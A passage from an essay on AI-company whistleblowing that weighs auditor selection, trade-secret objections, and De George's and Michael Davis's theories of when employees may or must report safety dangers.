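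The companies choose and pay their auditors, which can bring back the unilateralist's curse. Suppose releasing an AI model would do harm, with a true value of −1, and five firms could audit it, each judging as accurately as anyone in the basic model. A firm chosen at random would wrongly approve the release 16 per cent of the time. If the company could find out in advance which firm was the most lenient and hire that one, the release would be wrongly approved 58 per cent of the time.

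Accounting has dealt with the same problem. After Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts and the company collapsed, Congress required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors that hires the auditor and receives anonymous complaints about accounting. An AI company could copy this without a new law by letting a committee of independent directors appoint the safety auditor and telling staff they may contact it. Koch reports that President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding", so an auditor whose findings the company ignored would have no legal remedy under the accord. It could publish the findings or resign, if its contract allowed.

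AIWI also runs a service called Third Opinion for people who aren't sure they have anything to report. An insider can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The experts can't decide anything, but they can tell a worried employee that a problem is well known and under control, or that it is as bad as it looks. This partly solves the difficulty of getting a second opinion on a secret without disclosing it.

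### What the companies fear

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Anthropic did support SB 53. The trade-secret argument deserves a serious answer, because an idea for training models more cheaply may fit into a few sentences and be worth a great deal to a rival. Some technical details are also dangerous no matter who has them. Executives also can't run a company if anyone who loses a dispute can take the documents elsewhere. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees pass secrets to competitors without punishment.

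This is a strong argument against a general right to publish, but neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill creates one. Both protect reports to officials and managers, and California exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* notes few known cases of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets.

The safety of a secret also depends on the agency that receives it. If forty officials see a report and each has a one in a hundred chance of leaking it, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one will. The government could reduce this risk by limiting access to a few trained people and by sending inspectors to read the most dangerous material at the company instead of keeping copies. Until an agency has arrangements like these, an AI company has some reason to worry about what its staff might send there.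 It has much less reason to oppose publishing its own complaints procedure, which contains no secrets.

### De George's conditions

None of these channels settles what employees should do if they have used one and the danger remains. The philosopher Richard De George proposed a well-known test in the early 1980s while discussing the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. He thought it permissible to go public when three conditions hold:

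- The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
- The employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior.
- The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other internal routes, usually as far as the board.

Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will bring about the necessary change and be worth the risk.

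De George's conditions are similar to the principle of conformity. An employee who takes a worry to the board gives several other people a chance to show that it is mistaken. De George's impartial observer resembles the imagined vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but is a better test in one respect, because the employee has to ask what somebody else would conclude from the documents, not just what they would want.

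But De George requires good evidence only for a duty to speak, while the unilateralist's curse makes evidence most important in deciding whether speaking is permissible. Suppose a hundred employees share a mistaken worry, and the board has heard it and rejected it. Under De George's first three conditions, any of them who sincerely believes the harm is coming will think it permissible to go public, and the most worried probably will. Under the principle of conformity, each should treat the silence of the other ninety-nine as evidence against going public, though as weak evidence if the others are afraid to speak.

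His conditions can also be too strict. With each internal step, more people learn who is complaining, and a dishonest manager has more time to destroy evidence. The EU lets people skip steps in such cases, which seems right. He also assumes that the next step after the board is going public. An employee in California can now go to the attorney general without trying the board first, and a mistaken report there does far less harm than a mistaken leak.

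### Michael Davis and complicity

Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, criticized this approach in his 1996 article "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing". (He is not the Davis who wrote about the heckler's veto.) He argued that if the duty comes from preventing harm, it is hard to see why it should fall on people who will suffer so much for it, since morality doesn't normally require bystanders to ruin themselves. He added that whistleblowers seldom prevent much harm. One of his examples was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and testified after it exploded. His testimony couldn't save the seven astronauts, yet people regard him as a model whistleblower.

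Michael Davis instead based the duty on complicity. He argued that people must reveal what they know if they learned it through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily, if they justifiably and correctly believe that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong, and if their own work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. The purpose of speaking is to stop taking part in the wrong, so the duty doesn't depend on a good chance of success.

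This account closely fits safety staff at AI companies. Someone who writes a reassuring safety report for a model they believe is unsafe contributes to the danger in a way that a colleague in payroll does not. Outside activists have no duty of this kind under the account, because they aren't complicit. The account is harder to apply when the alleged wrong is taking a risk. Many researchers at these companies think that building advanced AI carefully is better than leaving it to others, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether the company is doing wrong.

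Michael Davis's complicity theory protects less against the unilateralist's curse than De George's conditions do. Under Davis's theory, the duty to blow the whistle arises only when the employee's beliefs are true, but a mistaken employee can't tell and will feel the same obligation. The employee with the most pessimistic view of the company will feel it first, and the theory doesn't require that person to consider why the others don't.

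However, he allowed that people could reveal what they know to a suitable representative of the public rather than to the public. A regulator can be that representative, so an employee could report a danger out of a sense of personal responsibility and still leave the decision to someone else. This satisfies both Michael Davis and the principle of conformity. The two OpenAI employees could have written to the attorney general after their executives turned them down, whether or not SB 53 protected them. But if OpenAI had broken no law, the attorney general could probably have done little.
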